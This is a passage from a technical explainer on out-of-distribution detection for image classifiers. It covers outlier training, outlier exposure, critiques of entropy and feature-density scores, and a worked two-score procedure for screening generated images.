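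The method can also score a code by averaging D over 32 images decoded from it, which would let a user avoid regions of codes that produce nonsense. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested this on 10,000 random codes and found that it beat two simpler scores. They had no true labels for which codes were OOD, so they labeled as OOD the half whose decoded images had the highest mutual information in an ensemble of classifiers. The test therefore shows that two measures of disagreement match, but it doesn't show whether either one identifies codes that produce nonsense.

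Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, later compared three ways of sampling the decoder's weights. They also proposed two simpler scores, which they reported did better than existing scores, including D.

### Training on outliers

Another option is to keep entropy as the score and train the classifier to have high entropy on foreign inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a second term to the usual loss:

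E_in[−log p(y | x)] + β E_out[KL(U ‖ p(y | x))]

The first average is over labelled training images and the second is over outliers. U gives every label the same probability, so the second term is zero when the model's prediction on every outlier does too. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

The choice of outliers matters because nobody can sample every kind of out-of-distribution input. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident near the training data. When they scattered the same number over a square 40 units wide, it was confident only in the region of the training data.

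They therefore trained a GAN to produce outliers near the edge of the training distribution. The usual GAN loss rewards the generator for images that look real, and an added term rewards it for images on which the classifier's prediction is spread across classes. They alternated between training the generator and training the classifier.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) states the assumption behind this, that high entropy learned at the boundary will spread to all inputs beyond it. Lee and colleagues' own results with real outliers show that it doesn't always spread. They trained classifiers on one dataset, used another as outliers, and measured AUROC with the maximum softmax probability.

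| Training data | Outliers | Test images | Usual loss | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.626 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 0.466 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN scenes | 0.407 | 0.348 |

Training the house-number classifier to be uncertain about varied photographs also made it uncertain about other photographs, whereas training the photograph classifier to be uncertain about house numbers had little effect on its uncertainty about other inputs.

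Generated outliers worked better, raising the share of LSUN scenes detected from 14.0% to 39.1% at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The 39.1% figure may be optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution dataset.

In the MNIST experiment, the boundary generator still produced some digit-like images. If a classifier is trained to be uncertain about those and then used to screen generated images, it could flag good digits as well as bad ones.

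Outlier exposure uses the same kind of loss with a large collection of real images instead of a generator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a set of photographs called TIN-597 as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, and cut accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

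Giving the classifier an extra "none of these" label has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

### Are these scores measuring the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than a poor choice of score, because neither entropy nor feature distance measures whether an image came from a different distribution. Entropy measures whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distance measures whether an image has unusual features.

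Uncertainty scores can err in both directions when used to flag out-of-distribution images. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are in-distribution but have high entropy, and uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures are out-of-distribution, yet their scores were indistinguishable from those of in-distribution photographs. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution ones on average.

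Feature-based scores had similar problems. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so a distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features of both familiar and foreign images to separate the two, but its AUROC was still below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

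Their objection holds even when p(x) is known exactly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), so they depend on what the foreign images are like. Suppose familiar data are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data are numbers from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging numbers with low p(x) means flagging those far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only large positive numbers gives 0.921, which is better only because the foreign data are centred above 0.

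Li and colleagues raise a separate objection to Bayesian methods. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows and disagreement disappears, even though foreign inputs still exist. In their three-class experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. But they put a posterior only on a final linear layer, which leaves few ways to fit the data. Ancell and colleagues used a more flexible network on synthetic images, and there more data improved detection. How fast disagreement disappears therefore depends on the model.

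No score computed from in-distribution data alone can detect every kind of out-of-distribution input, but a score can still be useful for a particular kind. DDU detects images of house numbers well, with an AUROC of 0.979, but nearly fails on ImageNet-O. Screening the output of a known generator is also easier than detecting out-of-distribution inputs in general, because the user can collect and label the generator's failures. These examples provide the missing information about p(x | OOD), at least until the generator changes.

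### Screening generated inputs with two scores

To screen generated images, one can check feature density first, as Mukhoti and colleagues advise, and then entropy. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, the surprise score or a logit score could replace density if it works better on the data being screened.

1. Set aside some real images, say 2,000, that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the Gaussians. The classifier is more certain about its own training images, and their features have higher density, so thresholds based on them would flag too many new images.
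2. Compute predictive entropy and feature density for each of the 2,000.
3. Set the entropy threshold so that it flags the 100 images with the highest entropy, and the density threshold so that it flags the 100 with the lowest density. Each flags 5% of real images, and together they flag between 5% and 10%.
4. Compute both scores for every generated image and sort the images into four groups.

| Density | Entropy | Likely meaning | Action |
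|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Familiar image with one clear label | Accept |
| High | High | Ambiguous image, or one that is hard for the classifier | Keep with several labels, or ask a person |
| Low | Low | Unfamiliar image with a confident but unreliable label | Reject or inspect |
| Low | High | Unfamiliar image with no clear label | Reject or inspect |

Plain predictive entropy is enough for the two high-density groups. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it measures ambiguity well once epistemic uncertainty is known to be low. Entropy has no clear meaning in the low-density groups, but separating the two by entropy shows which images an entropy filter alone would have missed. The smear that Smith and Gal's network confidently classified as a 2 would belong in the low-density, low-entropy group, unless its features had collapsed onto those of real digits.

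In the earlier example, a generator makes 900 clear digits, 50 ambiguous ones and 50 invalid images, and we assumed that the entropy threshold flags 5% of the clear digits, 80% of the ambiguous ones and 30% of the invalid images. Suppose the density threshold flags 5% of the clear and ambiguous digits and 80% of the invalid images, and that the two scores make their errors independently.

| Density | Entropy | Clear | Ambiguous | Invalid |
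|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 812 | 10 | 7 |
| High | High | 43 | 38 | 3 |
| Low | Low | 43 | 0 | 28 |
| Low | High | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Using entropy alone would have accepted 35 of the 50 invalid images. Using both scores accepts only 7, but flags 88 clear digits instead of 45. If the invalid images had features close to those of real digits, the density threshold might flag only 20% of them, and using both scores would accept 28.

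The user can't know these rates in advance, so the last step is to have people check a random sample from each group, including the accepted one. If they find 4 invalid images in a sample of 200 from the accepted group, about 2% of that group is probably invalid. The user should reset both thresholds after retraining the classifier or changing the number of posterior samples, and repeat the check whenever the generator changes.
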